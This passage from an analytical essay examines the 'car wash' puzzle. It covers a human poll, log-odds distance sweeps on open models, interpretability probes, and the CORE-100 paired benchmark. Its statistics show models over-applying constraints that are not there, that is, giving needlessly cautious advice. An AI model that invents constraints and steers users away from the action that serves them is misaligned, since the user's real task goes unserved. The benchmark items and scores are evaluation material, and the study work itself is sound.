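With 10,000 answers, chance has little effect on the result. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.715 × 0.285 / 10,000) ≈ 0.009,

or about 0.9 percentage points either way. This covers only the luck of which people in Rapidata's pool happened to answer. It would be just as small if half of them had tapped a button without reading the question.

A commenter on felix089's post complained that the poll didn't ask for reasons or screen out people who "just pick the first answer". Another, citing a Pew Research study from memory, said about 15% of American adults under 30 had claimed to be trained to operate a nuclear submarine. felix089 replied that Rapidata does screen its participants. According to Teikari, newcomers first answer questions with known answers, and more of these are later mixed in with ordinary tasks to keep a running score for each person.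 Wunderlich doesn't say whether the 71.5% figure excludes people with low scores or gives their answers less weight.

Rapidata also shuffles the answer options by default, so a person who always picked the first one would choose "drive" about half the time. Careless answers therefore pull the result towards 50%. If r is the share of respondents who tap at random, and a is the share of the others who choose "drive", the poll should find

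(1 − r) × a + r / 2.

If everyone who read the question answered correctly (a = 1), the formula gives 71.5% when r is 57%. At the other extreme, nobody tapped at random and 28.5% of attentive readers chose "walk". The poll is compatible with both extremes and everything in between. Random tapping could therefore account for at most 57% of the answers, but we can't tell from the poll how many people actually tapped at random.

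Estimating r, the share of random answers, requires other evidence about Rapidata's respondents. Teikari gave two crowds the same 300 questions, each asking which of two images matched a short text. On Rapidata, 91.6% of individual answers were right, compared with 98.0% on Prolific, a platform that pays participants by the hour. If every Rapidata error came from random tapping, about 17% of the answers were random. With r at 17%, the formula gives an a of about 76%, which would mean that roughly a quarter of the people who read the car wash question still chose "walk".

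This is a rough guide because the tasks were different. Some of the image questions required careful looking, such as counting ducks, so some of the errors were probably honest mistakes. But people may also read a written question more carelessly than they look at pictures. From these numbers, I think inattention explains some of the "walk" answers, but probably not most of them.

People can do much better under other conditions. Trained raters chose correctly in 96.5% of ratings on CORE-100, a set of test questions, but those questions were selected because raters agreed about them.

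### Comparing people with models

Wunderlich writes that the human rate is higher than that of "48 out of 53 models tested", but the number should be 46 according to Opper's figures. Five models scored 10/10 and two scored 8/10, so seven did better than the human rate of 71.5%, as Wunderlich acknowledges in the next sentence. The 48 is probably the number of models that did not get a perfect score.

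GPT-5 is one of the 46, but each of its ten answers counted for ten percentage points, so one more right answer would have put it ahead of the people. Its 7/10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%, as explained in the section on repeated runs.

Wunderlich's conclusion that GPT-5 "answered about as reliably as the average human" compares two different measures, and more runs wouldn't fix that. GPT-5's 70% is how often one model answered the same prompt correctly, while the 71.5% is the share of 10,000 people who answered correctly when asked once. Because each person answered only once, we can't tell how consistent they would be. If most of the people who chose "drive" would choose it every time, the typical person would score 10/10, like Claude Opus 4.6, and a minority would score close to zero. But many people might instead vary their answers, as GPT-5 did.

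Opper's single run is a closer match, since each model also answered once. In that run, 21% of models were right, compared with 71.5% of people. The gap is far too large to be explained by sampling error, and careless clicking probably narrowed it. However, Opper required the models to give a written reason, while Rapidata only asked people to choose.

Without people's reasons, we also can't tell how they reached their answers. Some may have picked "drive" because they drive everywhere, which would be a right answer for the wrong reason, like Sonar's. Others may have picked "walk" after reading the question carefully and imagining a different situation.

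### Whether the question leaves out too much

The question leaves out where the car is. A commenter in the same Hacker News thread remarked that the critics all assumed it was not yet at the car wash. If the owner had left it there earlier, walking would make sense. The speaker might also want to walk over first to pay or check the queue. Other commenters suggested less likely readings, including a toy car small enough to carry and a "car wash" that is a bottle of cleaning fluid at the end of the driveway.

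The usual reply relies on the work of Paul Grice, a philosopher of language. Grice argued that listeners understand more than a speaker literally says because they assume the speaker is cooperating, which includes giving as much information as the listener needs and staying relevant. *The Car Wash Test* applies this to the puzzle. If the speaker mentions no unusual circumstances, the listener should assume the ordinary ones: the car is with the speaker, it can be driven, and the speaker wants it washed at the nearby car wash.

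This reply works well against the idea that the car is already at the car wash. A speaker who had left it there would know that this affects the answer and would mention it. The speaker also offers driving as an option, which makes little sense if the car is there, unless they have a second one.

But the same assumptions can also support "walk". People don't usually ask a question when the answer is obvious, so a cooperative listener may look for a reading in which walking is a real possibility. One commenter said the first reaction to the question was a "parse error" rather than an obvious answer. Another thought the only acceptable response was to ask what the speaker meant. felix089 asked this commenter which option they would pick if they had to, and they answered that nobody faces such a choice outside riddles and games.

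I think "drive" is still the better answer when those are the only two options. Driving 50 metres wastes only a little fuel if the speaker just wants to pay or check the queue, whereas walking means going back for the car if the speaker wants it washed. Walking is clearly better only if the car is already at the car wash, which is the reading that Grice's assumptions make least likely.

The ambiguity also doesn't excuse most of the models. If they had assumed the car was already at the car wash, we would expect some of them to mention it. Instead, many recommend walking to avoid starting and parking the car, which implies that the car is still with the speaker. A few models did suggest a first visit on foot, and the objection that the question is ambiguous applies better to them.

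### Telling a model where the car is

One Hacker News user tested the ambiguity. GPT-5.2 had recommended walking, even with its reasoning set to high, and the user suspected it had interpreted the question as if the car were already at the car wash. When the user added a sentence saying that the car was at home, the model recommended driving, though it suggested walking over first if the user was worried about a queue.

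The result fits the user's explanation, but the extra sentence also draws attention to the car's location, so it could have worked as a hint. The trial was also informal, and GPT-5.2's answers may vary.

Someone replying to the first user objected that people don't normally need to say where their car is, just as they don't need to say that it has fuel or that they have the keys. This seems right as a complaint about the product, because people use chat assistants partly to avoid spelling everything out, but it doesn't explain why the model failed.

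Adding the extra sentence to the human poll would also have been useful. If far more than 71.5% of people had chosen "drive" after learning that the car was at home, ambiguity would probably explain many of the "walk" answers. Wunderlich reports results only for the original wording.

### Whether the puzzle tests the reading of intent

Marina Danilevsky, a senior research scientist at IBM, told IBM's online magazine that puzzles like this one test whether a model can assess user intent, which she defined as "knowing what someone means when they ask for something". She compared this to seeing a doctor, who can often tell what a patient needs to know even when the patient can't. A search engine given only a list of symptoms has much less information to work with.

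Danilevsky said people would "go crazy" if a model always asked what they meant, but that they also get angry when it jumps to conclusions. Her colleague Chris Hay agreed that constant questions would soon become annoying. Opper's test forced models to choose an answer, so it can't show which of them would have asked a sensible clarifying question.

She also doubted the point of inventing puzzles to trip up a model, since "you can make a person do that". The Rapidata poll partly supports her, because even on a cautious reading a fair number of attentive people seem to have chosen "walk". But it also limits this defence, because most people got the question right in a few seconds on a phone, while most models got it wrong.

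Intent is probably only part of the difficulty. To answer correctly, a model has to work out that the speaker wants the car washed on this trip, and that the car must therefore make the trip too. It can get the first step right and still miss the second. In *The Car Wash Test*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began by restating the goal of getting the car washed but still gave the wrong answer. It then invented workarounds, and conceded the point only on its third turn.

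## Why models advise walking

According to Wunderlich, most of the models have learned a rule of thumb, "short distance = walk", and can't override it. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, a sequel to the essay that tried the puzzle on nine AI systems, describes the same idea as two opposing forces. The stated distance pushes a model towards "walk", the need to have the car at the car wash pushes it towards "drive", and the stronger force determines the answer.

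The reasons models give in their answers fit this account. Jo sorted the failed answers from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment by type of mistake. About 70% treated the question as only about distance, about 20% added justifications such as saving fuel, and about 10% acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but recommended walking anyway.

Li and colleagues changed the distance and looked at how their seven open-weight models' preferences changed, which is a better test than these written reasons. Five of the models were Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. Of the seven, Opper tested only the two OpenAI models.

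### How strongly a model prefers walking

A model that answers "walk" every time might be nearly certain or only leaning that way. To tell the difference, Li and colleagues didn't let the models write a reply. They put the word "Final:" after the question and read off the probabilities that the model gave to "walk" and "drive" as the next word, counting variants such as "Walk" together. From these they calculated a score:

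s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

This is the log-odds of walking, using natural logarithms. A score of 0 means that the two answers are equally likely. At +1, "walk" is about 2.7 times as likely as "drive", and every further point multiplies the odds by 2.7 again. Negative scores favour "drive" in the same way. If "walk" and "drive" are the only options, the share for "walk" is

1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

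so a score of +2 gives "walk" 88%, and a score of −2 gives it 12%.

Log-odds are useful here because separate influences can be added up. A detail in the question that triples the odds of driving lowers the score by 1.1, whether the model was undecided or almost certain. In percentages, the same detail would take an undecided model from 50% "walk" to 25%, but a model at 99% only to 97%, where the effect would be easy to miss.

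All the models except GPT-OSS-120B preferred walking at 100 metres. An earlier version of the paper, which covered only these six failing models, reports average scores from +2.2 (90% "walk") to +13.8 (odds of nearly a million to one in favour of "walk"). Larger models weren't consistently better. Qwen3-14B scored +12.0, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored +4.7.

### Moving the car wash further away

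Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in 14 steps, roughly doubling it each time. As a control, they asked about a coffee shop at the same distances. Someone going for coffee doesn't need to bring the car, so the sensible answer changes from "walk" to "drive" as the trip gets longer. Each point on the curves averages five phrasings, which makes 140 prompts per model.

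If the need for the car settled the matter, the car wash curve would be flat and below zero, because driving is right at every distance. If the models ignored the errand altogether, the car wash curve would coincide with the coffee shop curve. And if the errand were one influence among several, the car wash curve would look like the coffee shop curve moved down by some amount:

s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) + c, where c is negative.

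The results most closely matched this shifted copy. The correlation between a model's two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, where 1 means they rise and fall in perfect proportion. The average shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1. The six failing models switched to "drive" only when the car wash was farther away, at a distance that ranged from 200 metres to 3 kilometres depending on the model.

So the models do take the errand into account. A shift of −2.0 multiplies the odds of driving by about 7, and a shift of −10.1 multiplies them by about 24,000. But by the formula above, a model advises driving only when the shift is larger than its preference for walking to the coffee shop. The model with the −10.1 shift was one of the six that advised walking at 100 metres, because its preference for walking short distances was even stronger.

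A right answer at a long distance is therefore weak evidence that a model accounted for the need to bring the car. A model that advises driving to a car wash 5 kilometres away may well give the same advice for a coffee shop at that distance.

The correlations are weaker evidence for a constant shift than they may seem. Two curves can correlate strongly even if one falls half as steeply as the other, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Any two curves that mostly fall with distance will also correlate to some degree. The switch from "walk" to "drive" is stronger evidence, because a model that treated the car's presence as decisive would have advised driving at every distance.

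The shift also doesn't show that a model worked out where the car has to be. Changing a coffee shop to a car wash adds words about cars to the question, and these might make "drive" a more likely answer by association alone.

Li and colleagues needed models whose probabilities they could read, so they could only infer that the leading commercial models fail for the same reason. They ran a rougher check on commercial models with their Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 questions in which an obvious cue often points to the wrong answer. For 19 of the scenarios, they wrote versions with a strong, a medium and a weak cue. In one scenario, the car wash is "literally 50 meters from my front door" in the strong version and about 2 miles away in the weak one.

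On average, 14 models were right 70% of the time with the strong cue, 76% with the medium one and 84% with the weak one. Accuracy rose at each step for 12 of the 14, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. We would expect this if the cue competes with the constraint. However, the result depends somewhat on the method. The earlier version of the paper counted a question as passed only if all ten answers were right, and it found no steady trend.

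### Why GPT-OSS-120B leaned towards driving

GPT-OSS-120B leaned towards driving even when the car wash was 10 metres away. Its average shift of −2.5 gives the estimate in the second row of this table.

| Destination 10 metres away | Score | "Walk" to "drive" | Share for "walk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee shop, measured | +0.9 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| Car wash, estimated from the average shift | −1.6 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
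| Car wash, measured | −2.1 | 1 to 8 | 11% |

The measured score is a little lower than the estimate because the shift at 10 metres was −3.0, slightly more than the model's average.

A shift of −2.5 is near the small end of the range for the seven models. GPT-OSS-120B got the right answer mainly because its initial preference for walking was weak enough for a modest shift to reverse. In the earlier version of the paper, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B had a similar average shift of −1.9, but it started with a much stronger preference for walking and still scored +2.7 for a car wash 10 metres away.

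This makes GPT-OSS-120B's score of 1/10 in Opper's test puzzling. The distance can't explain the difference, because Opper used 50 metres and the model leaned towards driving at both 10 and 100 metres. A model with an 11% chance of answering "walk" would give that answer at least nine times in only about one of every 50 million ten-run tests, so bad luck can't explain it either.

Opper's wording may have contributed. Opper asks about washing the car, which might suggest a job the owner does by hand, while Li and colleagues wrote about getting it washed. But the model leaned towards driving on all six of their phrasings, so Opper's wording would have to be unusually misleading to reverse the result so completely.

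The scoring method is a more likely cause, because only Opper had the model write a reply. When Li and colleagues let GPT-OSS-120B write its answers to questions with a presence constraint, it was right only 31.7% of the time on HOB and 48% on CORE-100. Those questions were different from the car wash question, but the results suggest that the model does worse once it starts writing. It may begin with the short distance and then go on to advise walking.

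*The Carwash Test, Part II* describes a similar reply from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, recorded on 27 April with reasoning mode on. The written reasoning reached "drive", then shifted to reading the question as a riddle and ended with "walk".

Alternatively, the "Final:" method may be a poor measure of this model's usual preferences. The score for the coffee shop implies a 29% chance that the model would recommend driving 10 metres for a coffee, which seems far too high. Either way, Opper's ten written replies are probably a better guide to what a user would have seen.

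### Hiding the goal or the distance

Li and colleagues also varied one part of the question at a time and recorded how much the score changed. They blanked out the goal of getting the car washed or replaced it with something neutral or contradictory, then did the same to the distance.

In the earlier version of the paper, contradicting the distance moved the six failing models' scores towards "drive" by 3.0 to 30.3 points, while contradicting the goal moved them by at most 3.5 points in either direction. Changing the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as changing the goal, depending on the model.

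A model may react to an edited question partly because the edit makes the text strange. Li and colleagues therefore used three kinds of edit and looked for results on which all three agreed. Every edit to the distance moved every model towards "drive". The edits to the goal had mixed results, as blanking it out moved three models towards "walk" and three towards "drive", while the neutral replacement moved all six towards "walk". The result of the neutral replacement is what should happen if the goal had been moving models towards "drive".

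The ratios are also hard to interpret because they divide by very small numbers. Qwen3-8B has the highest ratio, 38, because contradicting the goal moved the score by only 0.8. Some edits also changed the question more than others. Contradicting a short distance presumably means stating a long one, which is a good reason to drive. Removing the goal still leaves a question about a trip to a car wash, so a model could guess the purpose. The distance sweep avoids this problem by changing the whole errand, which made a difference of at least 2 points in every model.

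Li and colleagues then masked single words within the goal. In Qwen3-4B, words about washing slightly favoured "drive", but "car" and "vehicle" favoured "walk", and the effects largely cancelled out. They think this suggests that the model relies more on associations with individual words than on working out what the whole sentence implies. If the model were reasoning about where the car needs to be, "car" would be unlikely to favour walking.

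### The frame problem

The frame problem, which Jo and some Hacker News commenters saw in the wrong answers, comes from attempts to describe actions in formal logic. Suppose a program has a rule that someone who walks to a shop will be at the shop. It can't conclude that the person's car is still in the driveway unless it also has a rule that walking doesn't move cars. Almost every action leaves almost everything unchanged, so a program would need an enormous number of such rules.

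Philosophers later broadened this into the problem the commenters had in mind, which is how to pick out the few relevant facts without checking all the others.

The car wash question involves both versions. In the narrow version, a model has to account for the car staying at home if its owner walks. In the broad version, it has to recognise that the car's location matters more than the weather, the opening hours and everything else the question leaves out.

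Jo's experiment suggests that the greater difficulty is recognizing which facts are relevant. In one set of trials, the system prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was at home and the car was parked in the driveway, but the model still failed 14 times out of 20.

The frame problem explains why the question could be hard, but not why models give this particular wrong answer. A system that couldn't tell which facts matter might just as easily advise driving to a coffee shop next door. The models in the sweep advised walking when the car wash was near but not when it was far away, as the distance cue predicts. The two explanations fit together, because a model is more likely to overlook the car when the distance already suggests an answer.

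### Missing knowledge and "world models"

The models probably do know that a car has to be at the car wash. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* reports that models often stated the relevant everyday facts when prompted without the original task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always corrected itself when Jo asked how the car would get washed.

*The Car Wash Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the advice to training data. It argues that text about short trips is mostly about health, the environment and walkable cities, while text about taking an object somewhere for a service is rarer. Chris Hay of IBM made the related point that models can go wrong on a kind of question they haven't seen before.

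The distance cue may well come from this, but neither the post nor Hay gives any counts from training data. Unfamiliarity also can't be the whole explanation. Opper was already offering GPT-OSS-120B in February 2026, so the model can hardly have learned the right answer from the viral posts, but it still leaned toward that answer in Li and colleagues' test.

*The Car Wash Problem* also makes the stronger claim that language models lack a "true understanding of the world". On this view, they haven't learned the general principle that if an object has to be somewhere for a task, somebody has to take it there. Critics often say such a system has no "world model", meaning an internal representation of objects and how actions affect them.

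The errand moved all seven models' scores in the right direction, which we might not expect if they had no grasp of such things at all. Even a small model doesn't always favour walking when the distance is short. Li and colleagues' earlier version also varies the distance in a question about moving a sofa, which nobody can easily carry on foot. Qwen3-4B, which had the strongest preference for walking to the car wash at 100 metres, correctly preferred driving for the sofa at every distance.

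The sofa result doesn't prove that the model has a world model either. Texts about moving furniture often mention vans and cars, and that association alone could produce the right answer. The car wash question alone can't show whether models lack a world model, and the claim is hard to test until someone specifies what a model that has one would do differently.

### Evidence from inside the models

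All of this evidence is behavioural, since it compares what goes into a model with what comes out. Li and colleagues state that their tests don't support claims about internal mechanisms. Two small projects have looked inside models from the same Qwen family.

*Playing around with circuit tracing*, an informal write-up on a personal website, examines how Qwen3-14B uses distance to choose between walking and driving. When the prompt asked for a one-word answer and did not name the destination, the model switched to driving at about 6 kilometres. In the earlier version of Li and colleagues' sweep, where the destination was a car wash, the same model switched at about 1 kilometre. This is consistent with the errand making the model more likely to choose driving, but the prompts also differed in other ways.

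Circuit tracing breaks a model's internal activity into "features", patterns that each tend to respond to a recognisable theme, and maps how they affect each other. The project compared the maps for 3, 6 and 9 kilometres. It found few features that seemed to represent a distance as walkable or drivable. Many of the relevant features were about broader subjects, such as public transport or people's dependence on cars. Strengthening the public transport features pushed the model towards "walk", and strengthening the car dependence features pushed it towards "drive".

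In this model, distance therefore seems to act partly through general associations for and against driving, so "short distance = walk" may not be a single stored rule. These associations might help explain why so many wrong answers mention fuel and the environment. But the prompt didn't mention a car wash, so the project doesn't show how the errand affects the decision. The project also covered only features that appeared at all three distances, and may have missed some that respond specifically to short trips.

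*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) studied the car wash question itself in Qwen3-8B, with the car wash 100 metres away. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies and driving in 10, and made no clear recommendation in the other 6. At least 85% of the sampled replies recommended walking under every system prompt Jo tried, including one that put the car in the driveway.

Jo then used an "activation oracle", a second language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's internal activity. For 22 of the replies, Jo gave the oracle the activity from just before the recommendation and asked whether the recommendation would be "walk" or "drive". The oracle answered "walk" for 15 of the 22. It answered "walk" 17% of the time on activity from unrelated prompts.

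The 15 included five of the six replies that went on to recommend driving. Jo suggests that "walk" is the model's default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides it late. This would fit the idea of two competing influences, with distance the stronger at first.

Jo calls these results preliminary, and they warrant caution because the oracle was very sensitive to how Jo phrased the question. Jo tested it on activity from 16 replies, taken when the model was already writing its recommendation to walk. The oracle got 11 right when the question named the two options, but only 2 when Jo asked what answer the model was going to give.

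The oracle also answered "walk" more often before recommendations to drive (5 of 6) than before recommendations to walk (10 of 16). The samples are too small for the difference to mean much, but the results provide no evidence that the oracle could predict which recommendation would follow. It may have detected only that the text was about a short trip.

Jo did check whether the oracle was just repeating nearby words. In eight cases, the few words it examined mentioned driving but not walking, and it still answered "walk" in five of them. But Jo's comparison prompts were about unrelated subjects such as philosophy and recipes. A question about a car wash 50 kilometres away would be a better comparison, because the model would probably recommend driving. If the oracle still answered "walk", it would be responding to the subject of the question and not to the model's decision.

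## Whether answering "drive" shows reasoning about the car

Opper counted every "drive" as a right answer. A model might answer "drive" because it inferred that the car has to be at the car wash, or because it tends to choose the more cautious option whatever the errand. Either model would score 10/10. Li and colleagues argue that the car wash question alone can't distinguish the two, however often it is repeated, so they ask a second question in which the hidden constraint no longer applies.

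In one of their examples, the user wants to pick up a gift card from the car wash for a friend's birthday. The car wash is still five minutes away, but the car can stay at home, so walking makes sense. A model that worked out where the car has to be should switch from "drive" to "walk", while one that recommends driving to anything called a car wash will answer "drive" to both this question and the original.

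The gift card question is a better comparison than the coffee shop question in the distance sweeps for checking whether a model is reasoning about the car. Both change the reason for the trip, but the coffee shop question also removes the words "car wash".

### Scoring both versions

Li and colleagues start from two rates. The first, p_A, is how often a model picks the constraint-respecting action when the constraint applies. The second, p_R, is how often it picks the same action after an edit removes the constraint. For the car wash and the gift card, both are rates of answering "drive", and a perfect model would have a p_A of 1 and a p_R of 0. The difference between them is the model's selectivity:

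S = p_A − p_R.

Over-activation is p_R, the rate at which the model acts on a constraint that isn't there. The miss rate is 1 − p_A.

Paired accuracy is the model's average accuracy over the two versions. The model is right p_A of the time on the first and 1 − p_R of the time on the second, so

paired accuracy = (p_A + 1 − p_R) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2.

A model that always answers "drive", one that always answers "walk", and one that answers "drive" 80% of the time regardless of the errand all have a selectivity of 0 and a paired accuracy of 50%. One-sided accuracy, which uses only questions where the constraint applies, equals p_A. On that measure the three models would score 100%, 0% and 80%, although none of their answers depend on the constraint.

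Subtracting paired accuracy from one-sided accuracy gives the size of the distortion:

p_A − (p_A + 1 − p_R) / 2 = (p_A + p_R − 1) / 2 = (p_R − (1 − p_A)) / 2.

One-sided accuracy exceeds paired accuracy by half the difference between the over-activation rate and the miss rate. On Li and colleagues' test, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a p_A of 0.916 and a p_R of 0.306, so it missed 8.4% of the time and over-activated 30.6% of the time. Half the difference is 11.1 percentage points, so its one-sided accuracy was 91.6% but its paired accuracy was 80.5%.

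One-sided accuracy is too high only for models that err on the side of caution, inventing constraints more often than they miss them. If a model does both equally often, the two scores are equal, and if it misses constraints more often, one-sided accuracy is too low. Researchers therefore have to measure whether models err on the side of caution.

### How Li and colleagues built CORE-100

CORE-100 is a set of 100 everyday decisions, each written in two versions that differ in one fact and by at most two words in length. The gift card question comes from an older set by the same group and doesn't meet this standard, because its whole first sentence changes between versions. If a model's answer also changes, any of the new words could be the cause. In the older set, the two versions differed in length by about ten words on average, compared with a quarter of a word in CORE-100.

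Anthropic's Claude drafted the texts, and people decided the right answers. Li and colleagues hired 22 trained annotators, 20 to answer the questions and two to audit the pairs. Five people answered each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of five raters chose the action that respected the constraint when it applied, and at least four of five chose the other action when it didn't. The two auditors then compared the versions side by side, and both had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

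Finding 100 pairs that passed took three rounds and 141 candidates. Several candidates failed because the supposed constraint was doubtful. One relied on the claim that a jewellery shop won't replace a watch battery, though many do, and another on the claim that household bleach is no use in a swimming pool.

The older set's car wash scenario was also dropped. Li and colleagues record only that it failed validation after the one rewrite their rules permitted, so it's unclear whether the raters disagreed about the answer or there was some other problem. The original question might have failed too, since the 71.5% of people who chose "drive" in Opper's poll is below four in five, though careless clicks probably lowered that figure. CORE-100's results therefore come from similar questions, such as one about having new tyres fitted across the street.

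Li and colleagues wrote their analysis plan in advance, on 10 July 2026, and froze each batch of scenarios before collecting any model's answers to it. This kept them from choosing scenarios or statistics that made the models look bad. The safeguard isn't perfect, because 17 of the 100 scenarios had already appeared in a pilot, but leaving those out didn't change the main finding that one-sided accuracy is too high.

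They then put the questions to ten models as a forced choice, with an empty system prompt and seven samples of each version. Each scenario had the two main versions, a third that stated the constraint outright, and a fourth that added an irrelevant clause of similar length. This made 400 prompts and 2,800 calls per model. The constraint-respecting action came first in 43 scenarios and second in 57, so a model that always picked the first option would have scored close to chance.

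A simple program identified the choice in each answer. Many studies use a language model as the judge instead, but Li and colleagues found that this can cause serious grading errors in a paired test. They had GPT-5.4 grade 480 of the answers, which the program had already scored. When the grading instructions described the original constraint, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the constraint-free versions as wrong. When the instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the reply, all of its grades matched the program's.

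### What happened when the constraint went away

The last column of this table shows in how many of the 100 scenarios a model's most common answer was right for both versions.

| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Right both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 81 |
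| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 41 |

All ten models over-activated more often than they missed, so one-sided accuracy overstated their performance by 4 to 11 percentage points. The two measures also rank the models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 comes first on one-sided accuracy, with no misses, but fourth on paired accuracy, because in 19 scenarios it usually still chose the constraint-respecting action after the constraint was removed. On paired accuracy, GPT-5.4 drops from seventh to ninth and DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second.

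First and fourth place are seven scenarios apart, so a different hundred questions could easily rearrange the top five models. The gap between those five and GPT-5.4 or Llama 4 Scout is much larger and would probably remain.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model with higher selectivity than the human raters, who scored 0.867. Its lead of 0.009 is too small to mean much. A new group of people would probably score a little lower than the raters, because Li and colleagues calculated the human score from the same ratings they used to select the scenarios. Even the raters chose the constraint-respecting action about 10% of the time when nothing required it, so some over-activation is normal in people.

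The constraint-free versions also read a little less naturally. On a five-point scale, raters gave them averages of about 3.3 to 3.6 in the three rounds, compared with 4.0 to 4.2 for the originals. A slightly odd question may suggest that the person has an unstated reason for asking it, and a model could respond by giving the cautious answer. That might explain some of the over-activation, but the raters read the same questions and over-activated less than any of the models.

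Stating the constraint outright mostly helped the models that had been missing it. Compared with the irrelevant clause, it raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12, but no model outside the bottom four gained more than 6. The weaker models could therefore act on the constraint when told about it. The irrelevant clause made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the meaning of the added words rather than from the prompt being longer.

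### Whether over-activation is a serious mistake

Paired accuracy gives equal weight to driving unnecessarily to buy a gift card and walking to the car wash when the car needs washing. Only the second error makes the errand fail, so a user who mainly wants to avoid failed errands could reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6, which never missed a constraint, to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which occasionally did.

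Needless caution is sometimes expensive, though. A model that always recommends movers for heavy furniture may also recommend them for a box that one person could carry. How much harm an error does is also irrelevant to whether the model reasons about the constraint. A model that gives the same answer with and without the constraint isn't basing its answer on the constraint, even if that answer is harmless.

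High selectivity doesn't prove reasoning either. A model could learn to associate "wash" with driving and "gift card" with walking, and switch its answer without representing where the car is. Tightly matched pairs make this harder because fewer words differ between the prompts, and a model would need many such associations to handle 100 different scenarios. Still, because the test records only answers, it can show that a model's choice depends on the constraint but not how.

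### The car wash type of question is still the hardest

Li and colleagues sorted the scenarios into five types of constraint. Sixteen scenarios have a presence constraint, such as the car having to be at the car wash. The rest involve a method that can't do the job (carrying a sofa on foot), a condition that doesn't hold (driving on a flat tyre), a business that doesn't offer the service, or a missed step such as arriving after closing time.

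| Type of constraint | p_A | p_R | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Method can't do the job | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Condition doesn't hold | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Service not offered | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Missed step or closed | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

Over-activation is about equally common in every type of scenario, but most of the misses involve presence. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on the car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 got 47% of the presence scenarios right and essentially 100% of every other type, so almost all its misses came from 16 of the 100 questions. Llama 4 Scout got only 28% of the presence scenarios right, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got them all right.

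One possible reason is that the right answer to a presence question often sounds foolish. Checking the opening hours or hiring a van sounds prudent even without thinking about the details, whereas driving across a street sounds lazy. A model that generally favors prudent-sounding advice would then do well on the other four types without reasoning about them, and would fail on presence. If this fully explained the results, over-activation should also be clearly rarer on presence questions, since the same model would tend to advise walking. It is slightly rarer, but with 16 scenarios the difference could easily be chance. The breakdown by type also wasn't planned, so the exact figures deserve less confidence than the overall ranking, though a gap in p_A this wide is unlikely to be chance.

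### How much depends on the set and the grader

CORE100, an earlier set of 100 scenarios with almost the same name, gave rather different results. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested 14 models on it, let them answer freely, and had a Qwen model grade the replies. They subtracted accuracy without the constraint from accuracy with it. That difference equals over-activation minus misses, which is twice the amount by which one-sided accuracy exceeds paired accuracy.

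On the earlier set, GPT-5.4 scored 82.2% with the constraint and 79.2% without it, which put it among the "balanced" models. On the final CORE-100, it scored 91.6% and 69.4%, and one-sided accuracy overstated its performance more than any other model's. GPT-OSS-120B missed the constraint far more often than it over-activated on the earlier set, but did the opposite on CORE-100.

GPT-5.4 told the two versions apart about equally well on both sets, with a selectivity of 0.614 on the earlier set and 0.610 on the later one. Only its lean towards caution changed. Claude Opus 4.6's selectivity rose from 0.490, below GPT-5.4's, to 0.816, well above it. Opus over-activated a good deal on both sets, so the over-activation finding looks fairly robust, but its place in the ranking doesn't.

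The final CORE-100 is a better guide than the older material because it has human-checked answers and needs no judge. When people regraded a sample of the older replies, they agreed with the Qwen judge on 89% to 97% where the constraint hadn't been removed, but on only 75% to 87% where it had. Grading errors in the second group directly distort the measure of over-activation.

The final set has limits. A forced choice doesn't show what a model would say in open conversation, where it might recommend walking but mention a reason to drive. The questions are all in English. Claude's drafting could in principle have favoured the two Claude models, although they came fourth and sixth. The scores apply to the versions that companies were serving in July 2026. By then, some models may have learned "drive" from the viral posts about the car wash. A paired test partly corrects for this, because a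 model that has memorised "drive" loses marks on the version without the constraint.

The ranking also doesn't carry over to every test of unstated conditions. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* gave 12 models 1,145 tasks that can't work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded them with distracting numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, first on CORE-100, identified the problem and declined in only 14.4% of the tasks, compared with 44.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 41.2% for GPT-5.4. Scores are low by design because a strong model had already failed these tasks. More importantly, the test had no workable versions of the tasks for comparison, so it didn't penalize models that are quick to flag a problem. That may be part of the reason the two models with more over-activation scored higher.

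### Noticing the car without acting on it

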